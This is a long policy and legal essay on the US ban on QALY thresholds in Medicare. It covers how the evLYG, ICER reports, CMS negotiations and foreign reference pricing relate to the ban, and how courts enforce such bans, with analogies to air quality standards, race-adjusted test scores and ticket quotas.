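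Some rationing is already hidden from the public. The National Council on Disability, which wants to ban QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid, found little public evidence of how private insurers use them. In an interview the council cites, two representatives of companies that manage drug benefits said that "everybody" read ICER's reports but that payers rarely followed them exactly. A disabled patient whose insurer denies coverage may have no way of knowing whether a QALY calculation played a part. That makes the warning about hidden rationing plausible, but it doesn't show that explicit rationing by QALYs is fair. The warning would justify keeping QALYs only if hidden rationing treated disabled people at least as badly, and nobody appears to have measured that.

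An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that QALYs should be less of a problem in Medicare than in a national health system, because a Medicare threshold cannot shift money to the young and healthy, whom the programme doesn't cover. For Medicaid, the article proposes adjusting thresholds for different groups of patients instead of banning them. If this is right, the 2010 ban covers Medicare, where the bias is milder, but not Medicaid, where it may be worse. Some bias would remain in Medicare, however, since both patients in the ten-year example could be enrolled in it.

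### The 2026 study

In April 2026 ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, published a study in its journal, Value in Health, that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. ISPOR announced the study that September in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026). Peter Neumann, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the 2010 article against the ban and the 2024 commentary.

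In *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues first constructed five theoretical scenarios in which a treatment affected quality of life or survival in different ways, and compared the QALYs that disabled and non-disabled patients gained. Neither group always gained more. The result depended on how much the treatment changed each group's health weight and years of life.

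They then searched a Tufts registry of cost-effectiveness studies for published analyses of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease that matched these scenarios. In 9 of the 11 analyses they report, the disabled group did better on at least one of three tests: it gained more QALYs, it had a lower cost-per-QALY ratio, or the treatment both improved health and saved money.

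The study is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always work against disabled people. It also weakens the National Council on Disability's view that using them without discriminating is very difficult, "if not impossible". The council had relied on seven in-depth interviews, ethical arguments and examples of patients who could not get drugs in other countries, none of which shows how often QALYs put disabled patients at a disadvantage.

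But 11 analyses of three common diseases are not enough to estimate that frequency either. Treatment for rheumatoid arthritis can relieve the disability itself, and in such cases the QALY favours sicker patients. The search did not cover cystic fibrosis or Duchenne, from which critics take their main examples. A more informative study would look at life-extending treatments for people with permanent disabilities, and at what payers decided.

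Even a much larger study could not fully answer the critics. If disabled patients did better in 99 analyses out of 100, the payer in the ten-year example would still offer $400,000 less for the second patient's survival, and an advantage for people with arthritis would not help that patient. How much the study matters depends on what one means by discrimination. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as a policy that does not discriminate directly but imposes disadvantages on a group out of proportion to the benefits for others. Evidence about overall patterns is relevant to that definition but has little bearing on Harris's view that each person has a claim to equal treatment.

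US disability law may fall somewhere between the two. A law firm's report for ICER concluded that QALYs pose "absolutely no risk of discrimination against any patient group". DREDF replied that the law covers thoughtlessness and neglect as well as hostility, and that the Supreme Court has left room for claims against policies that prevent effective treatment of conditions mainly affecting disabled people. A court that took this approach might examine one disease at a time, and a favourable average across diseases would then be a weak defence. DREDF accepts that any such claim would depend on its facts.

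### Inaccurate measures and wrongful uses

Critics of QALYs give two reasons for wanting a ban, often together. They argue that the measure is inaccurate, and that using it to put a price on survival would be wrong even if it were accurate.

To separate them, suppose everyone, including the second patient, agreed that 0.6 was the right weight. The complaint about ignorant or prejudiced survey respondents would disappear. But the payer would still offer $600,000 for the second patient's ten years and $1,000,000 for the first's, and Harris would still call that unjust.

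Someone who wants to ban the QALY because its weights are inaccurate should be open to better weights, which would weaken the case for a ban. The bioethicist Sean Sinclair, in *How to avoid unfair discrimination against disabled patients in healthcare resource allocation*, proposes surveying the people a treatment is meant for instead of the general public. An argument for a ban also has to compare the QALY with the alternatives, because an inaccurate measure may be worth keeping if its replacement would be worse.

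Better data would not answer the objection that it is wrong to use QALYs this way, but that objection doesn't require anyone to stop measuring quality of life. ICER responded to the 2019 report by saying that Americans deserve to know whether a treatment improves or harms patients' quality of life. A critic could agree and still say that a payer must not use that information to value one person's survival below another's. Willke, Pizzi and colleagues, in *The Value of the Quality-Adjusted Life Years*, also say the issue is how people use the measure, but they conclude that with appropriate use it "will not be discriminatory".

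The 2010 ban mostly reflects the second reason, because it makes no exception for disability discounts that good surveys support. But it applies that reasoning inconsistently. The narrow reading of section 1182(e) lets a payer value a disabled person's survival at 60% of someone else's as one factor among several, and it is hard to see why that is acceptable if the discount itself is wrong. The section also forbids QALY thresholds for treatments that improve health without lengthening life, even though these thresholds don't discount anyone's survival and sicker patients often have the most to gain from such treatments.

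## What replaced the forbidden threshold in American health care

Congress ruled out QALY thresholds in Medicare in 2010 without saying how else to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. Payers still had to make that judgment, so some turned to a different measure and others kept using QALYs where the ban doesn't apply. Both political parties have proposed basing US drug prices on those in countries that use QALYs.

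### The equal value of life years gained

ICER developed the evLYG in 2018 to answer the criticism that QALYs devalue a year lived with a disability, according to PIPC's *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*. The ban did not force this change, because section 1182(e) does not bind private bodies. For the years a patient would have lived anyway, the evLYG counts improvements in health just as the QALY does. The two measures differ only in the weight they give to added years:

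QALYs gained = existing years × (new weight − old weight) + added years × new weight

evLYG = existing years × (new weight − old weight) + added years × 0.851

The 0.851 is the average health weight of US adults, as the blog Healthcare Economist (2023) explains. Nord and colleagues proposed the original approach in 1999 with a weight of 1.0, which gave more credit for survival.

Take again the two patients who would each gain ten years. At $100,000 per QALY, the payer's limit was $1,000,000 for the first, in full health, and $600,000 for the second, at a weight of 0.6. With the evLYG, the limit is the same for both:

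10 × 0.851 × $100,000 = $851,000

If each drug cost $800,000, the payer would now cover both. The limit for the second patient rises by $251,000, while the limit for the first falls by $149,000 because ICER gives survival in full health the same weight as survival in average health.

The result also depends on the dollar threshold. In *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment* (2023), Campbell, Whittington and Pearson, who all worked for ICER, calculated from a set of analyses that a threshold of $84,000 per evLYG would match one of $100,000 per QALY. At $84,000, the limit for each patient drops to about $715,000, and the payer would refuse both drugs.

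ICER does not make that adjustment. Its reference case, the document that sets out its standard methods, applies the same range of $100,000 to $150,000 to both measures (ICER, 2025). The estimate by Campbell and colleagues implies that a payer who switches to the evLYG without changing the dollar threshold will accept extra costs about 19% higher on average. The switch therefore corrects an unfairness between patients, but it also raises the prices that count as reasonable, which benefits drug companies.

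The evLYG has a drawback for disabled patients too. Suppose a better drug gave the second patient the same ten years without the disability. A payer using QALYs would offer $400,000 more for it, but a payer using the evLYG would offer nothing more. ICER's *2023 Value Assessment Framework* accepts that the QALY may sometimes better reflect the way severely ill patients weigh quality against length of life, and gives this as one reason for publishing both measures.

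QALYs remain standard in ICER's work. Membrino, Davies and Anderson, in *Beyond QALYs*, reviewed 54 ICER reports from 2019 to 2025. Of the 52 that gave cost-effectiveness ratios, all included a cost per QALY and 40 included a cost per evLYG. The newer evLYG has more influence than this count suggests, because ICER usually bases the top of its recommended price range on it.

Some drugs would fail the test even if they were free, as in the Duchenne study. For these, ICER's reference case calls for an extra analysis that leaves out other health care costs, starting with those unrelated to the disease, until it produces a realistic price.

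### Whether the evLYG is a "similar measure"

Section 1182(e) also forbids any "similar measure" that discounts the value of a life because of disability. The name "equal value of life years gained" (evLYG) is arguably a misnomer, according to an ISPOR article, because it suggests that the measure does not adjust for quality of life. Health weights still determine how much credit a treatment gets for improving the years a patient would have lived anyway.

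In the National Council on Disability's example of two wheelchair users, Connie gained 8 QALYs and Bill gained 18, because both drugs added 16 years but only Bill's also raised the health weight from 0.5 to 1. With the evLYG, Connie gains 16 × 0.851 = 13.6. Bill gains the same 13.6 plus 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the improvement in the four years he already had, for a total of 15.6. A payer that could afford only one drug would still choose Bill's, but no longer because it valued Connie's survival less. The evLYG is probably not a "similar measure" under the wording of section 1182(e).

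General disability law may be stricter than the QALY ban. *Use of QALYs for Domestic Drug Pricing and Potential Legal Issues* (2021), a Congressional Research Service memorandum to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, describes how officials treated Oregon's attempts to find a substitute in the early 1990s. Oregon's first plan ranked 709 treatments, partly using health weights from a telephone poll of 1,001 households, and would have paid for the top 587. After the federal government refused permission in August 1992, Oregon dropped the poll data and ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by whether they left the patient free of symptoms.

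The Justice Department objected that a "symptom", as Oregon defined it, was often the same as a disability. Federal health officials approved the plan in March 1993 on condition that Oregon remove that criterion. The final list, which took effect in February 1994, ranked treatments by their effect on mortality and used cost to break ties. Oregon then adjusted it to reflect community values, such as a preference for preventive care.

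These officials were applying the Americans with Disabilities Act, since section 1182(e) did not yet exist. But they judged the new criterion by its effect rather than its name, and a court could do the same with the evLYG. The memorandum concludes that a programme could not favour a heart patient who would recover fully over one who would gain years of life but need a wheelchair. Bill's remaining advantage looks similar to that preference. The Justice Department considered the prevention of death a neutral factor, so a simple count of lives saved or years added would be legally safer, but it would give no credit to treatments that improve health without extending life.

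### Private reports

ICER uses its calculations to recommend a price range for each drug. At the bottom of the range, the treatment costs $100,000 per QALY or evLYG, and at the top it costs $150,000. For a drug that adds ten years of life and has no other effects on health or costs, the price range based on evLYG would be $851,000 to about $1,277,000.

New York has used ICER's reports when negotiating drug prices for its Medicaid programme, according to ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY*. Other users include the Department of Veterans Affairs, UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Kaiser Permanente. ICER gives no figures for how much its reports changed what any of them paid or covered.

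The 2010 ban did not restrict any of these organisations, but the 2024 disability rule limits how New York's Medicaid programme may value longer life. That rule does not bind the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is not funded by the health department.

Several private insurers also run Medicare plans, which complicates their position. Section 1182(e) restricts the Health Secretary and doesn't mention these companies. An insurer could use the same ICER report for both its commercial customers and its Medicare members. Cammack's 2025 bill would close this gap.

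A private benchmark also doesn't legally bind manufacturers. When ICER reviewed Isembyld, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, it found small short-term benefits, unknown long-term benefits and a high rate of serious side effects. It recommended a price of up to about $30,000 a year. In September 2026 the manufacturer set a net price of around $310,000, according to ICER's newsletter (2026). FTI Consulting's *Price Isn’t Value or Cost* (2026), a critique of ICER's methods, cites ICER's finding that 16 of 23 drugs cost more than the recommended range. Insurers may still get discounts by citing the benchmark, but it doesn't work as a price limit.

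ICER has drafted a clause for states that want to restrict QALYs without banning them. Under the clause, a state could not use cost per QALY to single out patients for whom a treatment is less cost-effective because of age, severity of illness or an existing disability. It also could not use any measure that gives less value to extending a disabled person's life. It could still use QALYs to compare treatments that improve health. ICER has an interest in keeping its methods legal, but the clause fits the main complaint about discrimination better than section 1182(e) does.

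### Federal vaccine advice

According to ICER, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health also use cost per QALY to study questions such as whether the government should recommend a new childhood vaccine. Section 1182(e) doesn't prevent this, because a vaccine recommendation is not a decision about Medicare coverage.

The Affordable Care Act, which banned QALY thresholds in Medicare, also requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines that the CDC recommends on its advisers' advice. Cost per QALY is part of the evidence those advisers consider. They have no official cutoff, so even if the ban applied to them, the narrow reading would probably let them continue.

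### Studies that contain QALYs in Medicare price negotiations

Medicare's drug-price negotiations are the closest the programme comes to judging value for money. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had negotiated prices for 25 drugs by June 2026 and could add up to 20 a year from 2029, according to AJMC's *CMS Proposes Permanent Rules for Medicare Drug Price Negotiation* (2026). CMS has so far run the negotiations through guidance, but its authority to do so is expiring, so it has proposed permanent rules for 2029 onwards (CMS fact sheet, 2026).

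Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026) of 16 June, officials would check each cost-effectiveness measure in a study against the 2022 clause on valuing longer life, section 1182(e), and the general ban on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. They could use the measure if it is lawful. Otherwise they would have to exclude it, but could still consider the study's clinical findings, as under the earlier guidance. The proposal does not list approved measures, so it leaves open whether officials could use the evLYG.

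Suppose a study finds that a drug prevents 40 heart attacks per 1,000 patients and costs $120,000 per QALY. CMS could use the first finding but would set aside the second. ICER's reports contain many findings that CMS could use. Membrino and colleagues found that 34 of the 52 reports with ratios included at least one measure other than cost per QALY, life year or evLYG, such as the cost per heart attack avoided or per day free of depression symptoms.

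In July 2023, the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, a patient advocacy coalition, objected that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) "cannot easily dissect" cost-effectiveness calculations from conclusions about a treatment's clinical impact (PIPC, 2023). It also complained that the agency had "left the door open" to the equal value of life years gained (evLYG).

The first objection has some force. An official who crosses out a cost-per-QALY ratio can't forget having seen it, and can easily recalculate it if the file still contains the cost, the health weights and the length of the benefit. Excluding the health weights as well would prevent the recalculation, but would also remove much of the study's evidence on quality of life.

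Outsiders would find such influence hard to detect. The law requires CMS to consider many factors, including the manufacturer's research costs, the cost of alternative treatments and whether the drug meets an unmet need, but does not specify how much weight to give each one. CMS must give the manufacturer a short justification for its first offer. An offer that matched $100,000 per QALY could have other explanations.

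The law does set a numerical limit on each negotiated price, using a formula based on what Medicare already pays for the drug and its average price to non-federal buyers. This ceiling is a decision threshold, but it depends on past prices rather than health benefit, so a drug that has always cost too much for what it does will start with a high ceiling. Congress has accepted a numerical threshold in Medicare pricing as long as it doesn't depend on valuing patients' lives.

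### Prices from countries that use QALYs

Most-favoured-nation pricing ties what Americans pay for drugs to prices in other rich countries. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to pursue it. *International Reference Pricing Comes to America* (Sullivan, Grueger and Martin) describes a policy that combines voluntary agreements with manufacturers and three pricing models: GENEROUS for Medicaid, GLOBE for Medicare Part B and GUARD for Part D. Part B mainly covers outpatient care, including drugs that doctors administer, and Part D covers prescriptions from pharmacies.

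CMS proposed the GLOBE and GUARD models on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Comments on Proposed GLOBE and GUARD Models* explains that manufacturers would have to pay Medicare a rebate on certain drugs when US prices exceeded an international benchmark. Each model would run for seven years and cover about a quarter of the relevant Medicare patients.

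In its comments on GLOBE, PIPC (2026) argued that this would bring QALYs into Medicare from abroad, and it made the same objection to GUARD. The GLOBE comments cited an analysis by the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, which found that 18 of the 19 reference countries refer to QALYs. But a country can refer to QALYs without letting them decide prices. In the review that POST cites, which may not cover the same 19 countries, only three countries had a formal threshold.

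H.R. 3, an earlier Democratic bill that passed the House in December 2019 but went no further, shows how a foreign valuation could affect American prices. It would have capped negotiated prices at 120% of the average in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. If all six countries paid $50,000 per QALY for the second patient's drug, which yields six QALYs, each would pay $300,000 and the American cap would be $360,000. If they counted the ten added years in full, each would pay $500,000 and the cap would be $600,000. The American cap would therefore include the same 40% discount for disability, even though no American official had calculated a QALY.

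When a payer applies a coverage threshold, a low valuation can mean that the patient doesn't get the drug. Under an imported price, Medicare would still cover the drug but pay less for it, which might even reduce the patient's share of the cost. The patient loses only if the manufacturer withholds the drug or companies develop fewer like it. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026) makes a version of this argument against GLOBE, warning that the losses would fall disproportionately on older and disabled people because they stand to gain most from future medical advances.

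The 2021 memorandum gives a similar reading of the law, in which QALYs are most open to challenge when an agency uses them to decide which treatments to cover. Using them in pricing raises fewer concerns, partly because a lower price may not harm disabled patients.

A second obstacle is causation, because a plaintiff must show a fairly direct connection between the discrimination and the harm. With imported prices, the chain runs from a foreign survey to a health weight, a foreign payer's decision, an average of several countries' prices and finally a US price. The memorandum suggests that a court might well find this too remote. The law that governs federal agencies also requires disability to be the sole reason for the discrimination, but the Americans with Disabilities Act, which applies to states, does not. The outcome could be different if officials chose foreign prices to limit disabled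 patients' access to care.

The memorandum covers disability law and does not apply section 1182(e) to foreign prices. The Alliance for Aging Research cites that section in its objection, but read literally, the section forbids Medicare to use a QALY measure as a threshold. An average of foreign prices is a different number, even when QALYs influenced it. The objection would be stronger if Medicare copied the price of a single country that used a strict cutoff.

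The US government is barred from applying a QALY threshold in Medicare, but it appears to have helped raise one in Britain. The Alliance cites a report that links the April 2026 increase in NICE's range to a US-UK deal on drug prices. The highest cost NICE would normally accept for a treatment that yields six QALYs rose from £180,000 to £210,000. Higher British prices would raise the benchmark for GLOBE and GUARD.

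The effect on Medicare may be small. By September 2026 the White House had announced agreements with 26 companies, and *A hidden tradeoff in Trump's MFN drug deals* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports an estimate that these could reduce the projected Medicare savings by nearly 80%. Most details of the agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far foreign QALY assessments influenced the agreed prices.

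### What researchers have not measured

No study appears to have measured whether the 2010 ban changed what Medicare covers, what it pays or what researchers choose to study. The effect is hard to measure partly because Medicare had no QALY threshold before 2010, so there is no earlier policy to compare with the present one. It is also unclear whether Congress or the department would have adopted a threshold without the ban.

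The available figures are only loosely relevant. According to FTI Consulting, ICER found that median launch prices, after discounts and adjusted for inflation, rose by 51% among drugs approved from 2022 to 2024, but many things other than the ban could explain the increase. ICER's researchers clearly kept using the QALY, but the ban never applied to them, so their reports are poor evidence of whether it discouraged research, as some feared. A count of cost-per-QALY studies by researchers with and without PCORI funding would be more useful.

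Officials have shown signs of caution about QALYs. The Pink Sheet's *HHS Drug Pricing Plan* describes a federal plan in which officials raised the concern that QALYs could disadvantage disabled people. Their caution might reflect the ban, the campaign behind it or their own views. Comparing how Medicare and the Department of Veterans Affairs cover the same drugs could provide some evidence on coverage, although the two programmes differ in many other ways.

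### Adaptation and evasion

Much of what happened after 2010 was not evasion. The law allows people to use QALYs where the ban doesn't apply, and ICER removed the discount on disabled people's survival from the evLYG though no law required it.

It is better called evasion when a programme covered by the ban keeps the forbidden result and changes only its form. That result has two parts: a disabled person's life counts for less, and the decision depends on a fixed cutoff. An agency that renamed the QALY would keep both parts, while one that considered QALYs without a cutoff would keep only the first, provided its officials really used no cutoff. Imported prices are the hardest case because other countries may set them in a way that involves both parts, while Medicare itself applies neither.

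The table gives the five routes and the point at which each would become evasion.

| Route | Example from health care | When it becomes evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | ICER's evLYG; Oregon's revised rankings | The new measure keeps the disability discount under another name |
| Relocation | ICER's price ranges, which insurers and New York Medicaid consult | Medicare adopts a private body's QALY cutoff as its own |
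| Uncovered programmes | Veterans' care; federal vaccine research | Officials move a Medicare decision to an exempt body to avoid the ban |
| Evidence short of a threshold | Medicare's review of studies that contain QALYs | Officials follow the number in every case while calling it one factor |
| Import by reference | H.R. 3, GLOBE and GUARD | Medicare chooses reference countries because they apply QALY cutoffs |

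## How a legal ban on using a measure is enforced

A statute can forbid officials to decide a case by a particular number, and a court can overturn a decision that breaks the rule. But courts mostly judge an agency by its written reasons. If Medicare published a QALY cutoff under another name, a challenger could cite the text. A violation would be much harder to prove if officials followed the number in every case but described it as only one factor.

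### From the agency's decision to the court's order

Suppose Medicare refused to cover a drug because it cost $120,000 per QALY, above a limit of $100,000. Once the refusal was final, someone with standing could challenge it in federal court. Standing requires an injury that the agency's action caused and that a court could probably remedy. A manufacturer that lost sales or a patient who couldn't get the drug would have such an injury, but someone who merely disapproved of QALYs would not.

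The plaintiff would not have to prove that Medicare would otherwise have covered the drug. As *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Kennedy* (Childs, 2026) explains, people harmed by an agency's discretionary decision can generally challenge it for resting on an improper legal ground, even if the agency might later reach the same result lawfully.

The court would then read Medicare's explanation and apply the test from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (White, 1983), usually known as *State Farm*. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to fit about 99% of cars with automatic belts, most of which owners could easily detach, so the agency no longer expected much benefit. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it never considered requiring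 airbags alone.

Justice White's list of ways a decision can be arbitrary begins with an agency that "has relied on factors which Congress has not intended it to consider". The Court did not need that ground in State Farm, because the agency had failed to explain its decision. It would fit the imaginary refusal well, because Congress expressly excluded the QALY threshold and Medicare relied on one in its own explanation.

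Medicare's lawyers could not defend the refusal in court by arguing that the drug's trials were weak, because under State Farm courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency itself gave. In that case, the Court sent the matter back to the road safety agency for further consideration instead of ordering it to require airbags. Medicare would probably get the same chance, and could then refuse the drug again because of the weak trials if the evidence supported that. Federal law also requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, so a refusal that had given the weak trials as a separate and sufficient reason might survive the first lawsuit.

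A violation is harder to prove when officials haven't written down the forbidden reason. Judges rarely let plaintiffs question officials about their motives, though they sometimes reject an explanation that the evidence contradicts. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census appeared contrived. The evidence included internal documents, which plaintiffs don't usually obtain.

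### Who decides what a "similar measure" is

Agencies once had considerable power to interpret phrases such as "similar measure" in section 1182(e). Under a doctrine named after the 1984 Chevron case, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

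If Medicare adopted the evLYG and a manufacturer sued, the court would therefore decide for itself whether the evLYG is a "similar measure". The health department's opinion could still help persuade the court, especially if the department had reasoned carefully and held the same view for years. The department could also explain how analysts calculate the evLYG, a factual question on which it has expertise.

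Under Loper Bright, a statute can still give an agency discretion. If Congress had banned "any measure that the Secretary finds similar", a court would mostly check whether the Secretary had stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. Section 1182(e) contains no such words, so the judges' reading would probably prevail over the Secretary's.

Because courts decide what the ban covers, a health secretary, whatever their view of QALYs, could not narrow it by declaring that a renamed version was different or widen it to include every measure of quality of life. The drawback is that nobody can be sure of the ban's scope until a court rules.

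### Why section 1182(e) remains untested

No known court decision has applied section 1182(e) in the sixteen years since Congress passed it. Persad's 2015 article predicts how judges might read it. The closest judicial comment in the article is a nonbinding footnote from a 1999 air pollution case, eleven years before the ban. The court suggested judging a health effect by how badly off it leaves a person, instead of by how much it reduces the person's well-being. Under that approach, an injury to someone who was already disabled would not count for less.

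The simplest explanation for the lack of court cases is that Medicare appears never to have announced a QALY threshold that anyone could challenge. A plaintiff would also face several legal obstacles.

The first sentence of section 1182(e), which binds PCORI, may be the hardest to enforce. The Affordable Care Act describes PCORI as neither an agency nor an establishment of the US government. The Administrative Procedure Act, which most lawsuits of this kind rely on, applies only to agencies.

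Plaintiffs who sue over Medicare itself must usually take their claim through the programme's own appeals process first. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas ruled that a Medicare payment rule was unlawful. An appeals court then held that the claim had to go through Medicare's process before any court could hear it, and did not decide whether the judge was right. The hospital that brought the claim later won after meeting this requirement, according to the Northern District of Texas' decision in *Covenant Medical Center v. Kennedy* (2026).

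Only patients who need the treatment can use Medicare's special procedure for challenging coverage policies. Manufacturers, which have more money for lawyers, must challenge them some other way.

Court review is most limited for drug-price negotiation. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on administrative and judicial review* bars courts from reviewing which drugs Medicare selects and what maximum price it sets. If officials privately refused to pay more than $100,000 per QALY for a drug, its manufacturer could not simply ask a court to overturn the price.

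The manufacturer may still be able to challenge a general policy behind the price. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided Teva's challenge to the way Medicare grouped two versions of its drug Austedo. The government argued that the law barred Teva from asking the court to undo the drug's selection, and that Teva would gain nothing from a ruling that left the selection in place. Judge Childs called this a "jurisdictional vise" and rejected it, because the ban on review covers decisions about particular drugs but not the general legal standards Medicare uses to make them. The court then ruled against Teva on the grouping rule.

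By that reasoning, a manufacturer could challenge published guidance that told officials to use the evLYG, but not an unexplained price that happened to match an evLYG-based one. The same guidance might be harder to challenge in other courts. According to IPWatchdog's *Novo Nordisk Challenges to CMS Single Source Drug Determinations Fall to IRA's Bar* (2025), another appeals court had refused to hear Novo Nordisk's objection to Medicare's treatment of six products as one drug. Eight days after the Teva ruling, the government filed a *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) in a case about Botox, arguing that the ban on review still applied because the manufacturer was challenging a decision about one drug.

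Even when a statute expressly bars judicial review, a court may step in if an agency violates an unambiguous statutory command, the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. An openly declared limit of $100,000 per QALY would be a good candidate for this exception, but a limit based on the evLYG would be a poor one because it is debatable whether the ban covers that measure.

Manufacturers have strong reasons to look for such openings. They first challenged the negotiation programme mainly on constitutional grounds. Bullock's *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat* counts at least eighteen decisions against them before the Supreme Court declined to hear six manufacturers' challenges in May 2026. If Medicare published a policy resembling a QALY threshold, someone would probably sue.

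### Cost in air quality standards

The Clean Air Act is the best-known example of a law that bars an agency from considering a particular factor. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. After the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, businesses and several states argued that the agency should have considered the cost of compliance.

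The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). Congress did not mention cost in the Act's section on setting standards, though it told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act. The Court concluded that the law "unambiguously bars cost considerations" when the EPA sets standards. *Resources*, a magazine on environmental economics, points out that the ruling upheld a decades-old interpretation, so it did not force the EPA to change its practice.

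The EPA still produces cost information that it may not use to set air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires it to give states information about the cost of pollution controls, because the states choose which polluters must cut emissions and by how much. Under presidential orders, the EPA has also estimated the costs and benefits of new standards. When it tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, it published such an analysis but said it had not used the analysis to choose the limit.

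Officials who choose a limit can therefore know what each option would cost. The businesses in Whitman suggested that the EPA was secretly considering cost. The Court replied that proof of this would justify striking down the standards, but that suspicion was no reason to reinterpret the law. Such proof would be hard to get, because an official who rejects a stricter limit over its cost can write that the health evidence was too uncertain, and the evidence often is uncertain.

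Ozone and fine particles can do some harm at any concentration above zero, so a rule of protecting health regardless of cost would push the EPA's limits towards zero. The EPA has to set them higher. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, wrote that the agency could consider which risks people ordinarily accept and need not set limits that would ruin industry. This is sensible, but it lets the agency make a judgment much like one about cost.

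Presidents can take cost into account by delaying a new standard. In September 2011, President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone standard it was about to issue, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. The EPA left the old standard in place for longer, without writing cost into any standard.

Whitman still restricts the arguments that the EPA and industry can rely on, even if it can't control everything officials think about. The EPA cannot openly defend a weaker standard by saying that a stricter one would cost too much, and industry cannot win in court by proving that it would.

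### Race-adjusted test scores and score bands

During the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, ranked people who took its aptitude test against others of their own racial group, so two applicants with the same number of correct answers could get different percentile scores. Congress banned this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made it unlawful for employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

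The ban worked well against score adjustment, its immediate target, because an adjustment formula leaves a written record and anyone can compare two applicants' answers with their reported scores. But some employers still wanted a more diverse workforce than strict ranking by score would produce. One option was banding, which treats scores as tied when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

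A common formula for the width of a band is:

band width = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and reliability measures how consistent the test is, from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the band is 1.96 × 10 × √0.2, or about 8.8 points wide. If the best candidate scored 95, everyone with at least 86.2 would count as tied, and the employer could choose among them on other grounds. A less reliable test would produce a wider band and give the employer more freedom to choose.

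Courts accepted banding. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court let San Francisco's police department use score bands and consider race as one factor when choosing within them. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), another court described banding as an ordinary way to avoid meaningless distinctions between scores. Judge Posner added that banding would be unlawful if the city had adopted it to make black candidates' lower scores seem higher.

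Banding differs from the old practice because everyone in a band is treated the same whatever their race, at least until the employer starts choosing among them. It also has a statistical justification that race-adjusted percentiles lacked. But Posner's condition makes its legality depend on motive, which is harder to prove than an altered score. Choosing by race within a band would be riskier for a public employer now that the Supreme Court has ruled against race-conscious admissions.

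The Supreme Court blocked a cruder response in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Court ruled for the firefighters who had expected promotion. It reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test because of race, it may not discard the results for that reason either, unless it has strong evidence that keeping them would expose it to liability for discrimination. The plaintiffs had good evidence of the city's reasons because the city had discussed them in public hearings.

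### Ticket quotas

Many US states forbid police departments from giving each officer a quota of traffic tickets or arrests. Quotas encourage officers to stop people to meet a number that may have little to do with road safety.

California's Vehicle Code bans requirements on how many tickets an officer writes and, unusually, on how that number compares with other officers' totals. A department therefore can't replace "write 18 tickets" with "write as many as your colleagues". Supervisors may still consider ticket numbers when they evaluate an officer's overall performance, as long as the number is not the sole criterion for promotion or dismissal. Similarly, the narrow reading of section 1182(e) lets officials consider a number but not base a decision on it alone.

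Even so, motorcycle officers in Los Angeles said their commanders required 18 tickets a shift and punished those who complained. In 2011 a jury awarded two officers $2 million, and in 2013 the city agreed to pay nearly $6 million to settle with others. In New York, where the law forbids departments to punish officers for missing a quota, officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors in a Brooklyn precinct pressing for more summonses and stops. The Village Voice published excerpts in 2010.

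These cases show that some departments kept unwritten targets after the bans. They don't show how common such targets are or how many departments gave up quotas because of the law, since a department that obeyed would produce no lawsuit or recording.

Lawmakers can try to ban informal targets explicitly. Texas law forbids departments from adopting, "formally or informally", plans to evaluate officers by a predetermined number of tickets. A department therefore can't defend itself by saying that its plan was informal, but somebody still has to prove what a supervisor said.

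### What makes a ban enforceable

A plaintiff usually needs a record of how officials made the decision, and the bans above differ widely in the records they can expect.

| Ban | Where a forbidden use would appear | Who could sue | What decides instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALY thresholds in Medicare | Coverage decisions and published guidance, but perhaps not negotiated prices | Patients and manufacturers, within the limits on review | For coverage, whether care is "reasonable and necessary" |
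| Cost in air quality standards | The EPA's published reasons | Businesses, states and environmental groups | Protection of public health with a margin of safety |
| Race-adjusted test scores | Scoring formulas and lists of results | Candidates who lost a job or promotion | The unadjusted score or a band |
| Ticket quotas | Mostly testimony and secret recordings | Officers whom the department punished | Overall performance |

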